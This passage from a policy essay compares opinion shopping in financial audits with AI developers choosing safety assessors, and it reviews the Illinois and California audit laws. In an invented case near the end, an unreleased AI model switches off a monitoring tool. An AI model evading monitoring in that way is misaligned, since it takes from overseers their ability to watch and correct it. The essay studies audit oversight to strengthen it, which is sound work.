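Lennox uses the number of audit committee meetings to estimate whether committees took part in dismissal decisions. Committees held an average of 0.45 more meetings in the year of a dismissal, which suggests that some met specially to discuss it. The increase was 0.55 meetings where the committee approved the dismissal and 0.26 where it did not, so some of the committees that did not approve had probably taken no part. But opinion-shopping dismissals were not associated with fewer meetings, and Lennox concludes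 that their lower approval rate reflects disapproval rather than a lack of involvement. His estimates imply that a committee that took part had about a 73% chance of approving a typical ordinary dismissal and a 57% chance of approving a typical opinion-shopping one.

That conclusion depends heavily on how well the number of meetings measures participation. A committee at a troubled company may meet often to discuss its debts and still leave the auditor's dismissal to the full board. Lennox also had to predict the number of meetings from company size, partly because 167 of the 684 companies did not disclose how often their committees met. In his final model, he therefore used company size to estimate which committees took part.

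The data cannot show how many dismissals committees prevented, because companies did not disclose the committee's view when they kept their auditor. The figures give a rough idea of what a binding veto could have achieved. Even if all 61 missing approvals had been refusals, a veto would not have stopped the 37 shopping dismissals that committees approved or the 44 at companies with no known committee.

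Lennox also found that independent members were more likely to leave the committee when it was likely to have disapproved of a shopping dismissal. He did not observe which committees had objected but predicted their disapproval from how much the company stood to gain by switching, so the result may only mean that independent members left companies whose auditors had recently issued a modified opinion. If the committees did object, the members may have resigned in protest, or managers may have removed them. Lennox found no similar link for directors outside the committee, and controlling for financial health did not remove the effect. The effect was not significant for committee members with ties to the company, but a rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the difference between them and independent members could be due to chance.

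### Which committees protected auditors

In *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, Carcello and Neal (2003) studied companies that received a new going-concern opinion from one of the six largest audit firms between 1988 and 1999. Auditors were less likely to lose the client if the audit committee was more independent, had more expertise in governance and owned fewer shares in the company. The shareholding result makes sense if directors with a lot of their own money in the company also resent a going-concern warning. Committee independence protected auditors more strongly as the period went on. Independent members left at a higher rate after an auditor's dismissal, as Lennox also found.

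Carcello and Neal take this, together with their 2000 study, as evidence that when directors with ties to the company dominated the audit committee, managers could often press auditors to leave out a warning and dismiss those that refused. The 2000 study had found that distressed companies received more going-concern opinions when their committees were independent.

These comparisons probably overstate what a legal requirement can achieve, because managers who expect to fight their auditor have less reason to set up an independent committee. Lennox raises this objection to much of the research on committees. Suppose 10 in 100 auditors lose their client after a warning at companies with independent committees, compared with 20 in 100 at other companies. If half of that gap exists because more cooperative managers choose independent directors, making every committee independent would let only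 five of the extra ten auditors keep their clients.

Research on the period after the Act has found less evidence that committees make a difference. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and either going-concern opinions or the auditor dismissals that followed them. Committees may still matter, because once every listed company has an independent committee, the remaining differences between them may be too small to affect these outcomes.

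### Whether committee control is enough

Opinion shopping continued after 2002, so giving audit committees control did not end it. It fell temporarily among distressed companies in 2004–2006, but this coincided with both the new committee rules and the fear of lawsuits and regulators that followed Enron's collapse. The rules were still in force when shopping rose again, which suggests either that fear had caused much of the fall or that companies had learned to work with the new committees.

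This is weaker evidence against committees than it seems, because most of the companies counted as shoppers had kept their auditor. The power to veto a dismissal doesn't help when managers want to keep a lenient firm. To prevent this kind of shopping, a committee would have to replace an auditor that had caused no trouble, probably without knowing that another firm would have been stricter.

Overstock's audit committee had full legal control over hiring and dismissing the auditor in 2009, when it dismissed Grant Thornton in the middle of an accounting dispute. Whatever the committee's motive, the case shows that an independent committee may side with managers against an auditor. Committee control therefore does not fully prevent opinion shopping, although it may have prevented some dismissals.

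### Rules that remove the choice

A stricter approach is to limit the company's choice whoever makes it.

| Rule | Route it closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rotation (a maximum term) | Keeping a lenient auditor indefinitely | Choosing a lenient successor, or leaving a strict auditor before the limit |
| Mandatory retention (a minimum term) | Dismissing a strict auditor in mid-term | Choosing a lenient auditor at the start, or threatening not to renew |
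| Assignment by the state | Choosing the auditor | Bargaining over the accounts, withholding information, or lobbying whoever makes the assignment |

Rotation also weakens the threat of dismissal as the limit approaches. With a five-year limit, the auditor in the earlier quasi-rent example would have $60,000 of future profit to lose at its second opinion, but only $20,000 at its fourth and nothing at its fifth.

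Korea has tried both minimum and maximum terms for auditors, according to *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025). From 2000, companies on its main exchange had to keep the same auditor for three years at a time and could choose freely only in the first year of each term. The rule also applied to companies on the smaller KOSDAQ market from 2002. In 2006, Korea also banned companies from hiring the same firm for more than two terms in a row. The ban counted past years, so companies that had used one firm for six years or more had to change at once. The financial regulator proposed repealing the ban in 2008, and legislators voted in 2009 to end it from 2011.

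### Mandates that match a company's preference

A rule that forces a company to keep its auditor doesn't prevent opinion shopping if the company wanted to keep that auditor anyway. Suppose a company in the second year of its auditor's mandatory term has a 30% chance of a modified opinion from that auditor and a 45% chance from a new one. The company would have kept its auditor without the rule, but an observer can see only that it followed the law. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* calls this "disguised opinion shopping".

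The study adapts Lennox's method to Korean companies from 2000 to 2009. It uses data from companies that were free to choose their auditor to predict the opinions that companies without a choice would receive. It counts a company as a disguised shopper if the rule gave it the auditor predicted to be less likely to issue a modified opinion.

| | Company-years under the rule | Rule matched the predicted preference |
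|---|---|---|
| Had to keep auditor | 6,962 | 4,030 (57.9%) |
| Had to change auditor | 494 | 180 (36.4%) |
| Total | 7,456 | 4,210 (56.5%) |

Among companies that had to keep their auditor, the disguised shoppers were less likely to receive a modified opinion. If the other companies had a 55% chance of receiving one, the estimate implies that the disguised shoppers had about a 50% chance. They also had larger discretionary accruals, and the digits in their accounts departed further from the pattern expected in natural data. When they could choose again, they were less likely to change auditor. If 20% of the other companies switched, the estimate implies that about 12% of the disguised shoppers did. The study suggests that the disguised shoppers were rewarding auditors for their leniency.

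"Modified" has an unusually broad meaning here. About 55% of the Korean reports count as modified, mostly because the auditor added language about matters such as legal risks or dealings with related parties. Only 1.68% had qualified, adverse or disclaimed opinions. The accruals result held when the study stopped counting reports that mentioned related parties.

The evidence does not establish that these companies shopped for opinions. A company in the middle of a fixed term did not choose its auditor that year, and according to the study, a rule may match a company's preference by accident. Among companies that had to keep their auditor, the disguised shoppers were also more profitable and further from bankruptcy than the rest, which could explain their cleaner opinions if the study's controls missed part of the difference. Good financial health is a less likely explanation for their larger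 accruals, but their smaller size, younger age and less frequent use of the largest audit firms might explain them. Evidence of how these companies chose their auditor at the start of the term would better show whether they had shopped.

The study argues that minimum terms make auditors complacent because clients cannot dismiss them. Job security could make an auditor lazy if shareholders controlled the appointment and wanted strict audits, but it should make it easier to refuse managers who want leniency. A more convincing explanation is that Korean auditors could not threaten to resign, because until 2011 the rules did not formally allow them to do so over a client's undue influence or unreasonable demands.

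*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* cites two other Korean studies that are more favourable to minimum terms. Bae and others (2007) found smaller abnormal accruals and more modified opinions under mandatory retention. Lee and others (2024) found that, compared with free choice, retention reduced opinion shopping and rotation increased it. All these results can be true. Suppose 600 of 1,000 companies already use the more lenient auditor available to them, and 60 of the other 400 would switch to a more lenient auditor if they could. A minimum term stops those 60 from switching, which reduces opinion shopping overall, but the 600 keep their more lenient auditors.

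### Evidence on rotation

Among the Korean companies that had to change auditor, disguised shoppers did no better than the others on opinions or accruals. The study's explanation is that every new auditor was still learning about its client, which left little room for favours. But with only 180 disguised shoppers in this group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Rotation also forces many companies to look for an auditor at the same time, and audit firms compete for them. During the Korean rollout, Samjung-KPMG built a showroom to demonstrate its audit procedures, and Anjin-Deloitte sent proposals to every company that had to rotate. The PCAOB warned in 2011 that this kind of competition could encourage companies to seek more favourable opinions. Newton and colleagues found that shopping for internal control opinions was concentrated in competitive markets, which supports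 the concern.

*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* reports that Ruiz-Barbadillo and others (2009) found no change in going-concern reporting after Spain reversed a rotation policy, which it describes as only proposed. The finding suggests that rotation makes little difference, but a policy that had not yet forced companies to change auditor would be a poor test of mandatory rotation.

Italy provides a better test because companies there had to rotate auditors, but the results conflict. One study found that new auditors charged less and tolerated larger abnormal accruals, while another found smaller accruals after rotation once it controlled for fees. A third found that rotation had no benefit beyond that of changing the audit partner.

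Italian auditors also became more conservative in their final years with a client, as expected if they had less quasi-rent left to lose. But in Belgium, where a client can renew its auditor's three-year term, modified opinions also became more common in the final year, even though the auditor could lose the renewal. Auditors in both countries knew their clients better by then, which could explain both results without any change in their independence.

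European Union legislation passed in 2014 requires listed companies, banks and other public-interest entities to change audit firm at least every ten years. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* dates this requirement from 2020. A limit this long eventually ends a comfortable relationship between a company and its auditor, but it has little effect on a company that expects its first going-concern warning soon. A maximum term also does not by itself stop a company from leaving a strict auditor after two years.

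### Auditors assigned by the state

If the state assigned auditors, companies could not move to a lenient firm. In the earlier example of a strict and a lenient audit firm, companies receive 100 modified opinions when they can move freely. If a regulator instead assigned half of the 1,000 companies to each firm at random, they would receive about 200.

Random assignment would not make the opinions more consistent. Of the 200 companies on which the two firms disagree, about 100 would get a clean opinion and about 100 a modified one, depending only on which auditor they were assigned. The companies with clean opinions would also meet the Korean study's definition of disguised shoppers, although they had not chosen their auditor. To treat similar companies alike, the regulator would still have to bring the two firms' thresholds closer together.

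Having an outside body assign auditors removes the threat of dismissal only if the client has no say in the auditor's next appointment. The auditor then has more reason to please the body that assigns the work, which is a problem if that body has its own interest in the result, as Chinese local governments had in the companies they owned. Assigned auditors still depend on managers for much of their information. Frequent reassignment would also mean more first-year audits, in which the auditor knows least about the client.

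## AI developers that can replace a critical auditor

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier developers, mostly choose the outsiders who examine their safety work. An assessor might test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, try to get past its safeguards, or check whether the company followed its own safety policy. Applying the findings on financial audits to these assessments requires four premises:

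1. The developer picks its assessor and can drop it.
2. The assessor depends on the developer for fees or access.
3. Assessors differ in how strict they are.
4. Outsiders cannot see why a developer replaced one.

If all four are true, a developer can get more favourable assessments by choosing its assessor, even if every assessor is honest. But developers may not do this often. In Lennox's sample, roughly nine in ten companies kept their auditor after a modified opinion, although his model predicted a better opinion from a different auditor.

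### How well the premises fit AI assessment

AI developers can drop an assessor more freely than listed companies can drop an auditor. A listed company has to hire a replacement, but a developer usually does not, because the first US state law to require yearly audits, in Illinois, does not start them until 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers who share non-public information with assessors typically do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

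Assessors depend on developers for access as well as fees. Even a charity that takes no money from developers cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access. The quasi-rent in DeAngelo's argument would have to include the value of future access, such as the research an assessor could publish and the standing it would gain with governments.

AI assessors also have few possible clients. An assessor with four clients that pay equal fees loses 25% of its income when one leaves, while an accounting firm with 1,000 such clients loses 0.1%. DeAngelo's "collateral bond" may be weaker too. It protects an auditor's independence only if other clients would leave after the auditor was caught being lenient, and AI developers may not mind a lenient assessor unless their customers, insurers or regulators do.

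Assessors plausibly differ in strictness, but this premise is the hardest to test. Two competent assessors can give the same model different tools, prompts and amounts of time, and reach different conclusions about what it can do. Measuring the differences between assessors would take far more cases than the industry will produce. If ten developers each published one audit a year and changed auditors as often as listed companies do, there would be about one change a year. At that rate, matching Lennox's 828 dismissals would take more than 800 years. Outsiders will have to judge individual changes from documents, so the contents of those documents matter more than they do in financial auditing.

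Outsiders currently learn little about why a developer replaced an assessor. If an assessor is named in the documentation for one model but not the next, the developer may have dropped the assessor for being critical, or the assessor may have been busy. To find out which, an outsider would normally need the contract, the correspondence or someone involved who is willing to talk.

### Where the comparison with financial audits is weaker

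Financial auditors use standard forms of opinion, so a reader can tell a clean opinion from a disclaimer without knowing the firm that signed it. AI assessors have no standard forms, so if one reports "no evidence of serious risk" and another reports "limited testing found moderate capability", a reader cannot tell which is worse. This also weakens the assessor's position in a dispute. If a financial auditor cannot get the documents it needs, it can disclaim its opinion, and the SEC will not accept the accounts, whereas an AI assessor denied documents can often only publish a less complete report.

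A developer can also use several assessors at once, for example one for biological risks and another for cybersecurity. Whether this helps outsiders depends on who decides what to publish. If three assessors each independently have a 30% chance of finding a serious problem, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will find one, but outsiders may not learn of it if the developer chooses which reports to publish.

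| | One assessor | Three assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has at least one favourable report to publish | 70% | 97% |
| Readers see a critical report if the developer must publish everything | 30% | 66% |

Real assessors would often find the same problem, so the differences would be smaller. But a developer free to choose among reports could shop for an opinion without replacing anyone.

The shortage of qualified assessors limits opinion shopping, since a developer unhappy with one assessor may be unable to find another. Similarly, Newton and colleagues found no significant shopping for internal control opinions in less competitive local audit markets. Shopping is likely to become easier as more assessment firms enter the market. New entrants may also do worse work at first, as Kitto and colleagues found among firms new to public company audits. If experienced assessors then became stricter,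 developers could switch to the newer firms.

Developers can also get rid of a critical assessor gradually by reducing its access. An assessor might have six weeks with an unreleased model and its engineers one year, one week with a nearly finished version the next, and only the public product the year after that. The developer has not dismissed the assessor and may still list it as a partner. If the contract covered a single model, the developer can also end the relationship completely by never offering another. A count of auditor changes would not include either case.

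### The Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act makes Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers' safety practices, after California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws have no audit requirement similar to the one in SB 315.

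The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

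The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. Because the developer writes the framework, it can change the rules instead of shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose a framework requires a full set of cybersecurity tests before every release, and the auditor reports that the developer skipped them twice. The developer could look for an auditor that considers the omissions minor, or it could change the framework to require the tests only for major releases. A listed company cannot rewrite the accounting standards it is audited against. The developer would have to publish the new framework and justify the change within 30 days, so outsiders would at least know about it.

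The act leaves auditors room to disagree. It asks them to report whether the developer "substantially complied" and to describe "material deviations", but defines neither term. It also refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which may help little while the field is still developing them.

The act bars an audit if the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still has a reason to avoid a critical one, because it could lose the quasi-rent from future years' work. An explicit promise to renew the contract only after a clean report might break the rule, but an unspoken expectation would be much harder to challenge. The act sets no minimum term for the auditor's contract, so the developer can reconsider its choice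 every year.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer's permitted redactions still apply. But the act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

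#### Replacing an auditor under the act

The act does not require a developer to disclose that it has changed auditors or to explain why. Each report must name the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature, so a reader could notice a change by comparing two years' reports. But if a developer dismisses an auditor before the audit is finished, there will be no report from that auditor to publish. The developer could then hire a second firm and meet its yearly duty by publishing that firm's report. Overstock similarly dismissed Grant Thornton before it had issued any opinion, but the SEC's rules still required Overstock to report the dismissal.

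The state agency may be able to close part of this gap without a new law. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the agency requires, and renew it yearly or whenever that information materially changes. If the agency asked for the auditor's name, a change of auditor would probably require a new filing. But the agency has to publish only a list of the developers that have filed, so the public might not learn of the change even if the agency did.

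The act does not protect an auditor from dismissal or give a former auditor the right to respond to the developer's account. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor to protect trade secrets and security. The act's whistleblower section protects the developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The state's general Whistleblower Act excludes independent contractors, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*. An audit firm's staff may have some protection against their own employer if they report a violation, but that would not stop the developer from replacing the firm.

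A former auditor could use the public channel for reporting critical safety incidents. This would help if, for example, a model had caused a death while out of its developer's control, but not if the dispute was about which records the auditor could see. A developer risks a penalty if it makes a materially false statement about complying with its framework. It would therefore be safer for the developer to say nothing than to claim falsely that its former auditor had found no problems, as is also the case when listed companies change auditors.

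The penalties may be too small to deter developers from skipping an audit. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. A developer that expected a very damaging report might prefer to skip the audit and pay the penalty, although the missing report would itself attract attention.

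### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

California's SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors of AI with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the system a first in the nation. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly, would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits it.

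When designating an organisation, the agency must consider whether it is free from the developer's control. A developer may pay a designated organisation at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that break standards or have conflicts of interest. These rules could narrow the gap between strict and lenient auditors, as a common inspector does in financial auditing, but only among designated ones. A developer that finds them too strict can hire an undesignated auditor or go without one.

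The law may also give developers a new reason to want a favourable audit, and perhaps to shop for one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under one of the standards the law covers counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a developer that expects lawsuits would have more to gain from a clean report.

SB 813 comes closest to requiring auditors to report a change of auditor. Every year, a designated organisation must tell the agency and the legislature about changes in its funding that bear on its independence. Losing a developer that provided 40% of its income might qualify. But the organisation could report the loss many months later, redact the report, and leave out why the developer left.

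AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a state register may audit the controls and processes an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or have interests likely to impair their independence, though reasonable pay does not count as such an interest. An audit firm also may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. People who conduct the audit may not look for a job at the developer during that work. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have given them less reason to please a future employer.

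The law's most useful provision against the gradual exclusion of auditors requires them to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access they had. An auditor who had six weeks with a model last year and one week this year would have to report any material gap that resulted. But the report goes to the developer, and the law does not require the developer to publish it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
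|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No | No |
| Can pay depend on the results? | No | Not for designated organisations | No specific ban, but a general independence rule |
| Must the developer publish the audit report? | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
| Must anyone announce a change of auditor? | No | No, though a change in funding may reveal it | No |
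| Does the law protect an auditor from dismissal? | No | No | No |
| Does a former auditor have a right to respond? | No | No | No |

AB 1405 bars audit firms from retaliating against employees who report their firm's violations. That could help expose an auditor that gave in to a developer, if someone inside the firm objected, but it doesn't help a firm that refused and lost the work.

### Stronger audits and other ways to pay for them

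Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors get deep access to AI developers' confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but can rule out material deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

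Under the proposed safeguards for independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would wait before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from "shopping for favorable auditors". The proposals also include urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

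These proposals do more to reduce the auditor's dependence on the developer for fees than its dependence for access. An insurer, a government or a common fund could pay the auditor, but the developer would still control the models, records and staff. The problem may grow at higher assurance levels, because an assessor needs little cooperation to test a public product but depends on the developer at every step when the work requires training records and interviews with engineers. A right of access would help. Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but an auditor loses that right if the developer replaces it with another auditor.

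Terms that prevent opinion shopping would have to make it harder to drop an auditor, which is a drawback in a new field, where some of the first auditors will be poor. A developer stuck with an incompetent auditor for three years would get worse scrutiny than if it could leave. Requiring disclosure is a less risky first step because the developer can still leave but has to explain why.

An oversight body also needs the will to act quickly, which the PCAOB did not show with BF Borgers. Because there are only a few AI developers to audit, a single lenient auditor could cover much of the industry before the overseer stepped in. But the overseer could also review every audit instead of a sample, which the PCAOB could never do.

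Some contributors to the proposal belong to groups that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical obstacles well. Those groups could also gain from greater demand for audits. Developers and the public should therefore also have a say in the standards and fees, but the groups' potential gain is no reason to reject the proposal.

### Disclosing an invented change of auditor

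The SEC's Item 304 requires listed companies to disclose disagreements with a departing auditor, and a similar rule for AI developers could reveal such disagreements too. In an invented case, the Illinois audits are in their second year, and the 2028 report found one material deviation because the developer had released a model before finishing the tests its framework required.

During the 2029 audit, the auditor hears that an unreleased model used internally by the developer switched off a monitoring tool. The auditor asks for the raw logs. The developer offers written summaries, but the auditor says it cannot reach a conclusion without the logs. On 12 October, the developer ends the engagement and hires a firm that had told it in August that summaries would be enough. In December, the new auditor reports substantial compliance.

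Under the Illinois act, the public would see the December report and the new auditor's signature. A careful reader might learn from the methods section that the new auditor had relied on summaries, but not that the previous auditor had refused to do so. An Item 304-style notice, due within four business days, would give the public much more information.

| Subject | What the notice would disclose by 18 October |
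|---|---|
| End of the relationship | The developer dismissed the auditor before it finished the 2029 audit |
| Past findings | The 2028 report found a material deviation |
| Disagreement | The auditor wanted raw logs and the developer offered only summaries |
| Reportable event | The auditor had said it needed more evidence but left before getting it |
| Consultation | The new auditor had said in August that summaries would be enough |

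The old auditor would then have until 1 November to confirm or dispute this in a public letter, which would require an exception to its confidentiality agreement. The public notice could describe the dispute in general terms, while the attorney general received the details, to avoid showing attackers how to disable the monitoring tool.

Copying Item 304 unchanged would leave two large gaps. First, the developer could have kept the old auditor but refused to hand over the logs, and it would have had no dismissal to report. An AI rule should therefore also apply when a developer materially reduces an assessor's access or does not renew the assessor's contract. Second, if three other firms had refused to do the audit without the raw logs, Item 304 would not require the developer to mention them, because it did not hire them. With so few qualified auditors, requiring developers to disclose such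 refusals would add little work and would reveal a lot about why the developer chose the auditor it did.

The old auditor's letter would also depend on its records. In the Overstock dispute, Grant Thornton's notes might have settled whether the firm had changed its mind. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and stop them from keeping copies, so a dismissed AI auditor might have little to support its account. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, and an Illinois rule on auditor changes would need a similar requirement for unfinished audits.
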